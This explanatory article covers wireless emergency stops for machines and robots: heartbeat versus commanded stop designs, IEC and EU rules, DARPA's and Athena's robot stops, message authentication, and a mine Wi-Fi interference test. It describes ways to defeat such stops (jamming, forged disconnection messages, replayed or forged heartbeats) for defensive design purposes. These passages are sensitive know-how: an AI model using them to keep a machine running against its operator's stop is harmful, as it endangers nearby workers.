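# Jamming wireless emergency stops, and designs that stop the machine when the signal is lost

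## How a wireless emergency stop works and what jamming does to it

An emergency stop, or e-stop, is a function that halts a machine when a person triggers it to avert or reduce harm. The familiar form is a red button on a yellow background, wired into the circuit that powers the machine. A wireless emergency stop does the same job by radio, so a worker can carry the button on a belt while a crane, mobile robot or driverless truck moves without a cable. The radio link is the weak point. Distance or a steel wall can cut it, and other equipment can drown it out, which engineers call interference. Someone can also jam it by deliberately transmitting a signal that keeps the receiver from making out the messages meant for it.

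The effect of losing the wireless link depends on which of two stop designs the machine uses. In a commanded stop, pressing the button sends a stop message, and the machine halts when it receives the message. In a loss-of-signal stop, the transmitter sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals, and the machine runs only while heartbeats keep arriving. Pressing the button stops the heartbeats, which halts the machine. Builders use the loss-of-signal design on unmanned vehicles and in mines, fields and factories. Researchers have also proposed versions for AI, in which chips need a renewed licence to keep computing or software agents need renewed permission to keep acting.

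With a commanded stop, a jammer can keep the machine running while a person presses the button. The machine behaves the same with or without a working link, so the operator discovers the problem only when the button fails to stop it. With a loss-of-signal stop, the same transmission halts the machine within a fraction of a second, so jamming can no longer prevent a stop. This is a much better failure, but it produces false stops (stops that nobody requested and no hazard called for), which reduce the machine's availability, the share of time it can work.

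Many products combine the two. BWI Eagle's *Wireless E-Stop Systems*, a manufacturer's product page, describes a handset and a receiver that exchange heartbeats. While the link holds, the receiver keeps one or more relays energised and the machinery runs. Pressing the button drops the relays at once, and losing the link drops them after a set delay. The combination resists jamming only if pressing the button also ends the heartbeats. An attacker who blocks the stop message can then postpone the stop only by the set delay. If the handset kept sending ordinary heartbeats after the press, an attacker could block the stop message alone and the machine would keep running.

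### One heartbeat cycle

The main standard for such radio controls is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Safety of machinery* (2017), better known as IEC 62745, which covers the link between an operator's portable control and the machine. In the standard, a commanded stop is an "active stop" and a loss-of-signal stop is a "passive stop". Its requirements are a good guide to what happens in each cycle.

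A transmitter might send ten heartbeats a second. Each message carries an address code that identifies the intended receiver, the state of the operator's controls, and an error detection code, which is extra data that lets the receiver detect damage in transit. When the operator is not commanding anything, the transmitter sends a message with every command at rest, which IEC calls a neutral frame. This mainly maintains the link, so that the machine does not stop for lack of a signal while the operator is idle.

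The receiver then checks the message and accepts it as valid only if it passes the error check and carries the right address. It treats anything else as silence. This matters under jamming, when the receiver picks up plenty of radio energy but almost none of it carries a valid message. IEC lets designers choose between two tests for the error check. The first requires the chance of accepting a damaged message to stay below 1 in 100 million when noise flips one bit in a thousand. The second requires any two legitimate messages to differ in at least four bit positions (more for messages longer than 80 bits), so that a single flipped bit can't turn one into another.

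Safety functions must also meet a limit on undetected errors per hour, which is the stricter limit for heartbeats. This rate is the chance of an undetected error per message, multiplied by the number of messages per hour and the number of receivers. The IEC requires it to be below 1% of the dangerous-failure rate specified for the function. Ten heartbeats a second is 36,000 an hour, so a chance of 1 in 100 million per message would let a damaged heartbeat through about every four months. For a function specified at one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the highest rate allowed at the lowest safety level, the chance per message has to be below about 3 in a trillion.

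None of these checks proves who sent the message. An attacker who can copy or forge heartbeats could keep the machine running, which jamming alone cannot do.

A valid message resets the watchdog, a timer in hardware or software that counts the time since the last good heartbeat. The longest silence it accepts is the timeout. If heartbeats are sent every tenth of a second and the timeout is half a second, four missed heartbeats followed by a good one have no effect, because the timer starts again from zero. If the fifth is also missed, the watchdog expires and the safety relay opens.

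A safety relay is a switch that needs current to stay closed. When the current stops, a spring opens the contacts, so a dead receiver or a cut supply wire has the same effect as an expired watchdog. The open relay starts the machine's stopping sequence. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine either loses drive power immediately or uses that power to brake and loses it after stopping. Standstill is usually the safe state, the condition a machine goes into when people can no longer rely on its safety functions.

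Under IEC's rules, a restored link must not by itself restart anything hazardous when the signal returns. The receiver has to get a neutral frame before it responds to hazardous commands, and the operator has to do something deliberate, such as releasing a control and pressing it again. If someone pressed the emergency stop, the operator must also unlatch the button and reset at that handset. The standard suggests considering an extra fixed reset button at a place from which someone can see that the danger zone is empty. These rules prevent a machine from suddenly moving when a jammer switches off. They also make brief jamming more disruptive, because half a second of transmission stops the machine until somebody attends to it, which may take a long time on a remote site.

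### Three ways to break the link

Continuous jamming is the simplest kind. The attacker transmits noise on the channel without pause, and no message gets through while the noise is strong enough at the receiver. The attacker needs power but no knowledge of the messages, and a constant strong signal is comparatively easy to notice and trace.

A reactive jammer listens to the channel and transmits only when it detects a message, for just long enough to corrupt it. The jammer is harder to find because it is silent the rest of the time, but it has to detect and respond to each message before that short message ends, so it will miss some.

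The messages a jammer misses affect the two designs differently. If a jammer spoils nine messages out of ten, it can quickly stop a machine that expects ten heartbeats a second and halts after half a second without one. It needs to spoil five heartbeats in a row, which takes about 0.7 seconds on average. With a commanded stop, where the transmitter repeats the stop message ten times a second while the button is down, the same jammer has to spoil every message to keep the machine running, and one gets through after about a second on average. To have even odds of blocking the command for ten seconds, it would have to spoil about 99.3% of the messages. Blocking a well-repeated stop command is therefore harder than halting a machine that depends on heartbeats, and far more dangerous. A strong continuous jammer can do both.

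An attacker can use forged disconnection messages against an emergency stop that runs over Wi-Fi. Wi-Fi networks use management messages to admit and drop devices, and older configurations don't authenticate the message that ends a connection. An attacker in range can therefore send one that appears to come from the network's own access point. The device disconnects and has to rejoin, and if that takes longer than the timeout, the machine stops. The forged message is brief, and the attacker doesn't need to drown out the stop's signal. Newer Wi-Fi security settings authenticate these messages, which prevents this attack but not the other two.

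The watchdog cannot distinguish any of these from a flat battery or a worker who has walked out of range. The strength of the design is that it stops the machine without having to diagnose the cause, but for the same reason it cannot avoid unnecessary stops.

### What the timeout buys and costs

The timeout sets how long a machine can run while nobody can stop it by radio. With a half-second timeout, a machine moving at 5 metres a second (18 km/h) travels 2.5 metres before it starts to brake, and it travels further while braking. A shorter timeout reduces the distance travelled before braking but makes false stops more frequent.

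How much more frequent is a matter of simple probability, if each heartbeat gets lost independently with the same probability p. Let the machine stop after n losses in a row. To reach a run of k losses, the link must first reach a run of k − 1, which takes some expected number of heartbeats, E(k − 1). One more heartbeat then either completes the run, with probability p, or sends the count back to zero. That gives

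E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) E(k), or E(k) = (E(k − 1) + 1) / p.

Starting from E(0) = 0 and working up to n, the expected number of heartbeats before a false stop is

E(n) = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pⁿ = (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) pⁿ).

With ten heartbeats a second and n = 5, a link that loses 1% of its messages produces a false stop about once in 32 years. At 10% loss, false stops come about every 3.1 hours, and at 50%, about every 6.2 seconds. Under complete jamming, p is 1, so each of the sum's five terms is 1 and the machine stops after five missed heartbeats, or 0.5 seconds. The table adds a shorter and a longer timeout at the same heartbeat rate.

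| Losses in a row before a stop | Timeout | Travel at 5 m/s before braking | 1% lost | 10% lost | 50% lost | Complete jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 1.5 m | 28 hours | 1.9 minutes | 1.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 2.5 m | 32 years | 3.1 hours | 6.2 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 | 1 s | 5 m | about 320 billion years | 35 years | 3.4 minutes | 1 second |

On a link that loses one message in ten, doubling the timeout from half a second to one second cuts false stops from one every few hours to one every few decades, but the machine travels 2.5 metres further before it stops. That loss rate is realistic, since IEC takes one flipped bit in a thousand as typical of a radio channel with noise and interference, and at that rate about 9.5% of 100-bit messages arrive damaged. The longer timeout also keeps a very brief burst of jamming from stopping the machine, but it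 doesn't help against anyone who transmits for a whole second, and the machine then travels further before it stops.

Raising the heartbeat rate to twenty a second fits ten losses into the same half-second timeout, so the machine travels no farther before it stops. At 10% loss, the formula gives about 18 years between false stops, but that figure holds only if heartbeats are lost independently of one another.

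### Why real losses come in bursts

Heartbeat losses on a radio link are not independent. If they were, the chance of losing a fifth heartbeat after four losses would still be p. But whatever caused the first four losses is usually still there a tenth of a second later. A vehicle may have driven behind a steel rack, or the operator's body may be blocking the handset. Reflections off metal can cancel the signal at one spot, and a slow machine takes time to leave that spot. Another transmitter may hold the channel for a second or two. In all these cases, a fifth loss is almost certain after four.

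A link that works perfectly except for one completely blocked second in every hundred loses 1% of its heartbeats, the same as the link in the table with 32 years between false stops. But it loses ten heartbeats in a row during each blocked second, twice as many as the watchdog tolerates, so the machine stops every hundred seconds. Doubling the heartbeat rate would not help, because the link would then lose twenty in a row. A timeout longer than a second would prevent all of these stops.

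The average loss rate that a radio specification tends to quote is therefore of very little use for predicting false stops. It is more useful to know how often the link goes quiet for longer than the timeout, and someone has to measure that where the machine works, with the usual traffic and steel around it. The 320 billion years in the table shows why measurement is needed. The figure is calculated correctly, but the model stops describing real radio links long before it reaches intervals of that length.

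Where several handsets communicate with one machine at the same time, IEC requires an automatic stop if one of them becomes disabled, because the person holding it would otherwise have an emergency button that doesn't work. The rule is sensible, but each extra handset adds another link whose loss can stop the machine.

### What the standard and the law require

The IEC standard requires every system it covers to have an automatic stop that acts when no valid signal has arrived within a period the manufacturer declares. A risk assessment at the machine determines this period, which "should not exceed 0,5 s". In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so half a second is a strong default rather than a strict limit. The automatic stop must be at least as dependable as the best of the system's other safety-related stops, and a single fault anywhere in the system must not disable any of these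 stops.

There must also be a stop that a person triggers. IEC accepts an active stop, a passive stop, or an active stop followed by a passive one. According to a note, the active message is quicker because the receiver does not have to wait out the timeout. The operator must also have a ready way to silence the transmitter, for instance by pulling out the battery without a tool. This stops the machine because the receiver responds to the loss of signal, whereas a machine that stops only on command would keep running.

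The 2017 edition lists distance, battery failure and electromagnetic interference as causes of a passive stop, but has no clause on attackers. The draft second edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), adds a clause on cybersecurity and a table of attacks specific to these systems. An annex grades products by how hard their signal is to identify and track, and by their protection against jamming and "record and replay", in which an attacker records genuine messages and retransmits them. The draft defines cybersecurity to include availability as well as confidentiality and integrity, so it covers a jammer who only stops the machine. According to a note, the general standard for electrical equipment of machines does not allow a wireless button to be the only means of triggering a machine's emergency stop.

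The second edition of IEC's *Safety of machinery* is still a draft and not yet in force. National committees had until 20 February 2026 to vote on it, and in late May its catalogue entry still gave its status as "close of voting". The European listing gives 20 June 2027 as the publication date.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements that machinery must meet to be sold in the EU. A failed or faulty wireless control connection "shall not lead to a hazardous situation", and the emergency stop must be available at all times. Where the circumstances and risks make it appropriate, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would lead to a hazard. Jamming is so foreseeable that a machine relying on a radio command alone to stop seems unlikely to meet all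 of these requirements.

The European Union goes further for remote-controlled mobile machinery and requires both designs by law. The machine must stop automatically and immediately when it receives a stop signal, and also when "no validation signal is detected within a specified time". The Regulation does not set the length of that time. Autonomous mobile machinery that needs a supervisory function, through which a person monitors it remotely, must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. The Regulation does not cover machinery built specially for military or police use, or most agricultural tractors, which have their own EU regulation.

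All these provisions concern hazards and leave lost production to the owner. A machine that stops when jammed complies with them, however often this happens, unless the stop itself endangers somebody. For example, the European Union specifically requires that an interrupted connection not make the machine drop or throw what it is holding.

The Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. Parts of the industry wanted more time. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint industry position from the European machine-tool association CECIMO, says that companies and authorities may interpret some requirements differently because these have to align with other new EU laws. The consolidated legal text of 29 May 2026 still kept both the provisions and the date. In July the EU amended the Regulation to fit the AI Act, but accounts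 of the amendment from the Northern Ireland Assembly and the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, still give 20 January 2027. On the present schedule, manufacturers will have to deal with foreseeable attacks on their radio links about five months before IEC publishes its scale for protection against jamming.

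## Unmanned ground vehicles: stopping on command and stopping on silence

Builders of unmanned ground vehicles use both stop designs. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) describes a stop triggered by a command, for robots that explore tunnels and caves. Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, describe a rescue robot whose motors lose power when it loses its radio links. The choice depends largely on where the robot works and who is near it.

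### A stop that waits for a message

DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, ran a contest called the Subterranean Challenge, with live events from 2019 to 2021. Teams of robots went underground to map a course and find objects such as backpacks, phones and simulated survivors. After each run, DARPA's staff had to walk in and collect the robots, some of which might still be moving.

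For this purpose DARPA specified a 9-gram radio receiver for every mobile robot over half a kilogram. The robot's computer monitors one output pin on the receiver. The pin is LOW at power-up, which means "run", and stays LOW until a stop message arrives. It then switches to HIGH and stays HIGH even if the messages cease. The robot has 30 seconds from the switch to stop completely. Restarting the receiver or sending it a reset command returns the pin to LOW, but during an official run teams need permission from DARPA's staff to reset it.

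The handheld transmitters normally send nothing, because the teams' own radios may use the same frequency band. When someone switches a transmitter on, it broadcasts the stop message at full power, 5 to 30 times a second. Receivers that pick up the message can relay it to robots further in, as can the fixed gates that track robots along the course. Each team's receivers have their own encryption key, which keeps stray stop messages from halting its robots during a scored run.

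A receiver that has lost power puts no voltage on its pin. Because LOW means "run", the robot probably cannot distinguish it from a working receiver that has received nothing. DARPA's guide does not discuss this side effect. A team that queried the receiver over its data connection, which DARPA offered as an alternative to reading the pin, could at least notice that the replies had stopped.

### Why silence could not mean stop underground

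DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) lists severe communication problems among the course's difficulties. DARPA wanted robots that could work with "degraded and unreliable communication links" and barred team members from entering the course. A robot that halted after half a second without a signal would have stopped at the first bend that cut its link. It could not have driven back into range, and nobody could have fetched it until the run ended.

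DARPA's *Questions and Answers* (2021) records a team raising this problem in 2018. The team planned for its robots to keep exploring if the link to the operator failed. It asked whether the emergency stop had to work from the operator's console, a requirement that would rule out this plan. DARPA answered that the remote stop was a portable device for recovering robots beyond the base station's range. It told another team that it did not expect to end a run solely because communication had failed.

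DARPA says it kept its transmitters silent to avoid interfering with the teams' radios. A heartbeat would probably also have immobilised the robots, though this is inferred from the rules. DARPA could in principle have sent heartbeats from the tracking gates, but the gates would have had to cover every passage without gaps and transmit throughout the run in a band that teams were using.

The commanded stop was also easier to justify here than it would be in a factory. Only DARPA's staff could enter the course, so a robot out of radio range mostly endangered itself and the course. The risk to people rose when staff walked in to collect the robots, but they carried the transmitter with them. They could send the stop message from a distance and wait, which helps explain the generous 30 seconds.

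### What jamming would do to the recovery stop

Judging from the design, a jammer that blocked every stop message would leave the pin LOW and the robot running, and staff would have no warning because silence is normal on this link.

Repeating the stop message makes it harder to block, because a single valid message latches the pin. For a 50% chance of blocking the stop for 30 seconds, a jammer would have to spoil about 99.5% of the messages if the transmitter sends five a second, or 99.9% if it sends thirty. The radios also hop between frequencies, so noise on one channel misses most of the traffic. Strong noise across the whole band, close to the robot, would still defeat both measures. The encryption keys would not help, since they only determine which messages a receiver accepts.

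DARPA did not rely on this link alone. The recovery stop was Tier 2 of a three-tier system, and DARPA's *Qualification Guide* (2021) required teams to demonstrate all three tiers on video for each type of robot.

| Stop | Who triggers it | Robots that need it | Time allowed to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: team's wireless stop | The team, from its base station or a portable transmitter | All mobile robots | 30 seconds for one robot, 60 seconds for all robots in range |
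| Tier 2: recovery stop | DARPA's staff on the course | Over 0.5 kg | 30 seconds |
| Tier 3: button on the robot | Someone beside the robot | Over 10 kg | 5 seconds |

The tiers serve different people at different times. A team needs to stop its own robots during a run, and its stop only has to work within range of its own communication system. Recovery staff need a stop that works deep in the course after the team's link is lost. In 2018 DARPA still expected each team to hand over its own portable stop devices, perhaps several if it had many robots. A common receiver let staff carry one type of transmitter instead, which was presumably part of its appeal.

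The button on the robot needs no radio, so jamming cannot block it, but pressing it means walking up to a robot that may be moving. Robots between 0.5 and 10 kilograms did not need a button. If a jammer had blocked both wireless stops on a robot without one, staff would have had to grab the robot or wait for its battery to run down. A single jammer could block both if a team's own wireless stop used the same band as DARPA's receiver. DARPA required the robot's logic to keep the tiers separate, so that a LOW pin on the recovery receiver could never prevent a stop triggered by either of the other tiers.

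### A robot that stops after 300 milliseconds

Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt built Athena, a 50-kilogram tracked robot with a long arm, for disaster sites. Its motors have power only while the remote stop's receiver holds a pin HIGH, the reverse of DARPA's convention. A dead receiver should therefore stop Athena, but would probably leave one of DARPA's robots running.

The handset sends its current state, run or stop, over three radio links at once. Bluetooth Low Energy and ESP-NOW, a simple protocol for the low-cost chips in the handset and receiver, each carry about 20 messages a second. LoRa, a slow, long-range radio technology, carries about nine. When the operator presses the button, the handset sends the new state immediately. If no data arrives over any link for 300 milliseconds, the stop activates automatically.

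At its top speed of 1.5 metres a second, Athena covers 45 centimetres in 300 milliseconds and could cover 45 metres in the 30 seconds that DARPA allows.

Using three links reduces false stops, because the robot stops only when all three are silent. LoRa alone would do badly because its messages arrive about 110 milliseconds apart, so two losses in a row use up the timeout. If LoRa lost 1% of its messages independently, the formula for false stops gives one about every 19 minutes. The extra links also make jamming harder. Bluetooth and ESP-NOW share the 2.4 GHz band, but LoRa usually uses much lower frequencies, so an attacker would have to jam both bands to stop the robot.

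Fabian and colleagues tested the remote stop in five settings, switching it 1,000 times in each. They measured the delay between the handset releasing the stop and the robot's board restoring motor power. They timed the release rather than the stop because voltage takes time to fade after a cut, and because the 300-millisecond timeout could have cut the power by itself and distorted the result.

| Setting | Delay | Longest delay |
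|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight, 12 m | 8 ± 3 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ± 5 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ± 4 ms | 62 ms |
| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ± 29 ms | 128 ms |
| LoRa alone, clear line of sight, 12 m | 249 ± 4 ms | 268 ms |

With all three links working, a message takes far less time to arrive than the timeout, even through a wall, so pressing the button should normally stop Athena well before the watchdog would. With LoRa alone, the message takes only slightly less time than the timeout.

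This is good evidence that the handset works at short range. It is weaker evidence about jamming, because the test did not measure how long the robot takes to stop when all the links fall silent. The test also did not count false stops over a working day. Even 1,000 successes out of 1,000 would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of messages fail in that setting. This evidence may well be enough for an experimental robot with a remote stop that costs about 83 euros in materials, but an industrial safety function needs much stronger evidence.

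Commercial products for unmanned vehicles use the same principle. Torc Robotics' *SafeStop Wireless Emergency Stop System*, a manufacturer's data sheet, describes a handset that updates the vehicle 20 times a second from up to six miles away. A watchdog engages the stop if no message arrives within the time the customer has set. The handset also sounds an alarm when it loses the link, so the operator can tell why the vehicle has stopped.

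Builders also have to decide what the stop does to the robot. Athena's board cuts power to the motors, and the handset has a second button for a soft stop that leaves the power on. DARPA (2026) kept the recovery stop in the rules of its Triage Challenge, a later contest in which robots assess casualties, but added guidance that the stop should halt a ground vehicle's movement without powering the vehicle down. DARPA may have added this because a robot that keeps its power can hold a raised arm still and keep reporting its position.

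### Putting the watchdog at the right level

A machine that loses its link stops only if something on board detects the loss and acts on it. Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024), in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, learned this with two motorised trash barrels they drove around New York plazas. Hidden researchers steered the robots over Wi-Fi, while passers-by thought the robots were autonomous. A researcher had to hold down a gamepad button to make a robot move, and releasing the button stopped it.

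In the early version, letting go of the button sent a stop command, and the robot had to receive that command to stop. The design was therefore not a loss-of-signal stop, though it looks like one because the robot moves only while someone is holding the button. In one early test, a robot drove out of range just before the command arrived, and its motor controller, the circuit board that drives the wheels, kept executing the last message it had received. Bu and colleagues point out that the operator's software could not help at that stage because it could no longer reach the robot.

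A watchdog on the motor controller solved the problem. The software now has to keep sending commands, even when the commanded speed is zero. If none arrives for one second, the controller shuts down the motors, whatever the last command was, and someone has to clear the lock before the robot can move again.

The position of the watchdog matters because commands pass through several devices on their way to the wheels. In this robot, they go from the gamepad through the operator's software and over Wi-Fi to a small onboard computer, which passes them to the motor controller. A watchdog on the operator's side could detect a lost link but could not stop the robot. One on the onboard computer could stop the robot when the Wi-Fi fails, but not if that computer crashes. The motor controller is the last device before the motors, so a watchdog there can stop the robot after a failure anywhere earlier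 in the chain, provided that the failure stops commands from arriving.

That condition is easy to break. If the onboard computer kept repeating the last command to keep the motion smooth, the motor controller would still receive messages after the operator's signal was lost, and its watchdog would never expire. The heartbeat therefore has to come from the operator's control, and no device in between should generate a replacement when it is missing.

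### Heartbeats that an attacker cannot supply

Jamming alone cannot keep a loss-of-signal machine running, but jamming combined with old or forged heartbeats can. If the operator presses the stop button while jamming blocks the handset's signal, the watchdog should expire and stop the machine. But each old or forged heartbeat the receiver accepts restarts the watchdog. While this continues, the machine keeps running and the operator cannot stop it by radio, just as they could not stop a jammed machine that relies on a stop command.

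To rule this out, each heartbeat has to be fresh, come from the genuine handset, and be meant for this particular machine. Some simple receivers check none of this and treat the presence of a carrier, the steady radio wave that conveys a transmitter's messages, as proof that the link is working. Any other transmitter on the same frequency might then keep the machine running.

**Freshness** can fail without an attacker. Network equipment may queue messages when a link is poor and deliver them late, so a vehicle can keep receiving heartbeats after the operator's unit has stopped sending them. A two-way keepalive lets the vehicle reject these old messages. The operator's unit and the vehicle send each other messages numbered in sequence. In a simple version, the vehicle sends message 812 and resets its watchdog only when it gets a reply that quotes 812. The reply shows that the operator's unit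 was working after the vehicle sent its message. The vehicle ignores replies that quote older numbers.

The vehicle can also reject replies that take too long, which puts a firm limit on the delay before a stop. If it accepts replies for up to 0.2 seconds and its timeout is 0.5 seconds, it starts to stop no more than 0.7 seconds after the operator's unit goes silent. One-way numbering sets no such limit because, although it lets the vehicle reject a message it has already accepted, a delayed heartbeat arriving for the first time still has an unused number.

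The two-way exchange can share the link that carries the driving commands, so it doesn't need a separate radio. Over Wi-Fi, a message and its reply usually take less than 10 milliseconds, which leaves time for many retries within a half-second timeout. Pressing the button also sends an explicit stop message, which normally arrives in about 10 milliseconds. The scheme works as long as messages normally arrive much faster than the timeout. A slow or congested link would cause false stops.

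**Authenticity** needs more than sequence numbers, because anyone who can read the messages can see the numbers. Bonaci, Herron and colleagues demonstrated this in *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015) on the Raven II, a research robot for remote surgery. The robot checked sequence numbers but accepted valid messages from any source, and the researchers took control of it. They recommend authenticating every message as the minimum for any remotely operated robot on a public network.

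A common way to do this is with a message authentication code. The handset and the machine share a secret key, which the handset uses to calculate a short tag from the contents of each message, including its number. The machine repeats the calculation and treats a message with the wrong tag as silence. The error detection codes in the IEC standard cannot prevent forgery, because anyone who knows the method can calculate a correct code. If each of the vehicle's requests also contains an unpredictable number that it uses only once, as in some designs for chip licences, nobody can collect valid replies in advance.

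The extra computing load is a weak argument against such protection. When Bonaci and colleagues encrypted the messages between the surgeon's console and the robot, memory use rose by about 3,000 kilobytes and processor use did not noticeably increase. But they ran the encryption on a separate desktop-class computer, so the figures do not apply directly to the small chip in a handset.

**Tying the heartbeat to one machine** matters when several similar machines work together. DARPA gave all the receivers in a team the same encryption key. That suits a stop message, because stopping an extra robot does little harm. A shared key could be dangerous with heartbeats, because a message meant for one robot might keep another running after its operator had pressed the button. Giving each pair of handset and machine its own key avoids this, as does including the machine's identity in the part of the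 message that the tag protects. People can mix up machines too, so Bu and colleagues advise labelling both the gamepads and the robots when the robots look identical.

The Athena paper describes no authentication of the handset's messages. The design as published should stop the robot when all three links are jammed, but there is no evidence that it would resist forged heartbeats. The extra links are a disadvantage against forgery, because a message accepted on any one of them keeps the timeout from expiring.

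Forged messages can also stop a machine that should be running. Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers* reports that forged emergency stops could keep cranes and hoists out of action, and Bonaci and colleagues kept the Raven II unusable by repeatedly triggering its emergency stop. Authenticating stop commands as well as heartbeats prevents outsiders from forging them.

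## An interference test of a wireless stop button for mine conveyors

In theory, interference with a loss-of-signal stop can cause only false stops. In *Wireless Coexistence in Mining*, Sunderman, Coder and colleagues (2024) tested this on a commercial stop button by running Wi-Fi beside it until the link broke. They work at the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches workplace safety, and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods.

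A worker wears the pushbutton unit, and a fixed controller keeps a safety relay energised while the radio link works. The relay opens if the worker presses the button or the link is lost. The conveyor's own control system then brings the belt to a safe state.

Mines are a difficult place for such a link because they are adding radio systems for voice, tracking, remote driving and proximity detection. Many of these share unlicensed bands, where a device has to accept whatever interference it receives. Jacksha, Sunderman and Bissonette (2023) point out in *Wireless Coexistence* that mining has no regulations, standards or guidelines of its own for keeping these systems from disrupting one another. They cite a network supplier that tells mines to keep all other equipment off 2.4 GHz wherever its system for driverless underground vehicles operates. According to Jacksha (2023), in *Coexistence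 and Safety of Wireless Systems In Mining*, US rules let a mine's tunnel radio system transmit on any frequency without a radiation limit, provided the signal stays underground. A stop button may therefore receive signals underground that it would never receive on the surface.

### What a coexistence test measures

Wireless coexistence is the ability of a radio system to work while other systems nearby also work. The American standard ANSI C63.27 describes how to test it. Medical device makers are the standard's main users, but it applies to any radio product.

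Testers first define the product's "functional wireless performance", meaning the functions that depend on radio and whose failure would have unacceptable consequences. Sunderman and colleagues required the stop button to send a stop if, and only if, someone pressed it, and required that a reset get through afterwards. Because of the "only if", a false stop also counted as a failure.

Testers then choose an interfering signal that the product is likely to encounter and an observable sign of whether the product still works. Like many products, this one didn't expose its message counts or delays, so the team wired an indicator lamp to the safety relay and watched the lamp.

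### Why Wi-Fi is hard on a frequency-hopping link

The stop button uses frequency hopping, in which its two units change channel in a sequence that both know, across the band from 2.400 to 2.483 GHz. Interference on one narrow channel spoils only the messages sent there, and the next message goes out on another channel. Hopping therefore breaks up the runs of lost messages that would trip a watchdog.

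Wi-Fi removes much of this advantage because it occupies 20 or 40 MHz of the 83 MHz at once. Suppose a link sends ten heartbeats a second, each on a channel picked at random from 83 channels 1 MHz wide, and stops the conveyor after five losses in a row. If interference destroys every message it overlaps, the formula for false stops gives one about every 13 years when the interference is one channel wide, every 2.7 minutes when it is 20 MHz wide, and every 7 seconds when it is 40 MHz wide. These settings are only illustrative because the product's protocol is proprietary.

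Unlike some frequency-hopping radios, this product doesn't detect and skip busy channels, so it keeps sending messages in the part of the band that Wi-Fi occupies.

### Weakening the link until the relay opened

The team put the pushbutton unit, the controller, a Wi-Fi access point and a Wi-Fi client in separate shielded boxes and joined them with cables. To simulate distance, they used attenuators, which weaken a signal by a set number of decibels (dB). A 10 dB reduction cuts the power to a tenth, 20 dB to a hundredth and 90 dB to a billionth. The access point sent data to the client as fast as the channel allowed, so the interference was heavier than most real Wi-Fi traffic would cause.

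At a Wi-Fi power of 30 dBm (1 watt), the team tested both channel widths at centre frequencies of 2.422, 2.447 and 2.452 GHz. At 20 dBm (0.1 watts) and 10 dBm (0.01 watts), they tested both widths at 2.447 GHz only. This gave ten combinations, but the upper two frequencies are so close that they expose the link to almost the same interference.

For each combination, the team raised the attenuation at the pushbutton unit from 0 to 90 dB in 1 dB steps and watched the lamp for 30 seconds at each step. They repeated this with different amounts of attenuation at the controller. One sweep of 91 steps takes about 45 minutes.

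If the lamp stayed lit for the whole 30 seconds, the link counted as on. If it blinked, the link was intermittent, meaning the relay was opening and closing and would have caused false stops on the conveyor. If it stayed dark, the link was off. Each chart also has a line showing where the link fails from signal loss alone, with no Wi-Fi present. The intermittent region short of that line is due to Wi-Fi, and it shrank as the Wi-Fi power fell.

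The blinking indicates that the relay closed again by itself whenever the link recovered, so the conveyor's control system would have to prevent an automatic restart.

The charts could also place an unreliable link in the "on" region. A link that averages one false stop every ten minutes has about a 95% chance of having none during a 30-second observation, but stops that frequent would be intolerable on a working conveyor.

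### Only false stops

Sunderman and colleagues saw no case in which the pushbutton failed to send an actual stop. Every failure they observed was a false stop.

This result is expected from a design that stops the machine when the signal is lost, but the test was still useful because a fault in the product's software could have kept the relay closed. The team does not report how many times they pressed the button or at which settings, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the test.

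Interference could also have delayed a stop by up to the length of the timeout, and the test did not measure that delay. With a timeout of half a second, a belt moving at 3 metres a second could drag a trapped worker 1.5 metres further before the relay opened. Fabian and colleagues measured the delay of their rescue robot's stop, but without an interfering transmitter.

The test also didn't include a deliberate jammer. A jammer that covered the whole band would leave the link no clear channels, so it should open the relay more reliably than Wi-Fi did. A more dangerous attack would block only the stop message and let heartbeats through. Wi-Fi interference can't do that, so the test provides no evidence about such an attack.

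### How much Wi-Fi the link could tolerate

To compare settings, the team calculated a threshold, which is how far the signal loss on the stop link can exceed the loss between the Wi-Fi transmitter and the pushbutton unit before false stops begin. A higher threshold is better because the stop link can be weaker and still work.

| Wi-Fi power | Extra loss tolerated, 40 MHz Wi-Fi | Extra loss tolerated, 20 MHz Wi-Fi |
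|---|---|---|
| 1 W (30 dBm) | 40 dB | 46 dB |
| 0.1 W (20 dBm) | 49 dB | 60 dB |
| 0.01 W (10 dBm) | 68 dB | 79 dB |

If the Wi-Fi signal loses 50 dB on its way to the pushbutton unit, the stop link can tolerate a loss of up to 90 dB with 40 MHz Wi-Fi at 1 watt. At 0.01 watts, it can tolerate up to 118 dB.

These numbers are easy to read backwards because Sunderman and colleagues introduce the figure as the received power of the stop signal divided by that of the Wi-Fi. On that definition, a larger threshold would mean a more fragile link, but their equations and discussion use the difference in losses.

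Narrower Wi-Fi channels helped at every power level, as expected for a frequency-hopping link. With 40 MHz channels, a 10 dB cut in Wi-Fi power raised the threshold by 9 dB, and a second 10 dB cut raised it by another 19 dB. Each cut should have raised it by 10 dB if only the strength of the Wi-Fi mattered. Sunderman and colleagues take this discrepancy as a sign that models may not match measurements.

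The controller withstood interference better than the pushbutton unit. With 40 MHz Wi-Fi at 1 watt, its threshold was 49 dB, compared with 40 dB for the pushbutton unit. Interference only disrupts receivers, so the pushbutton unit probably has to receive messages as well as send them. Workers carry this more vulnerable unit around the mine, past the access points.

### From decibels to metres

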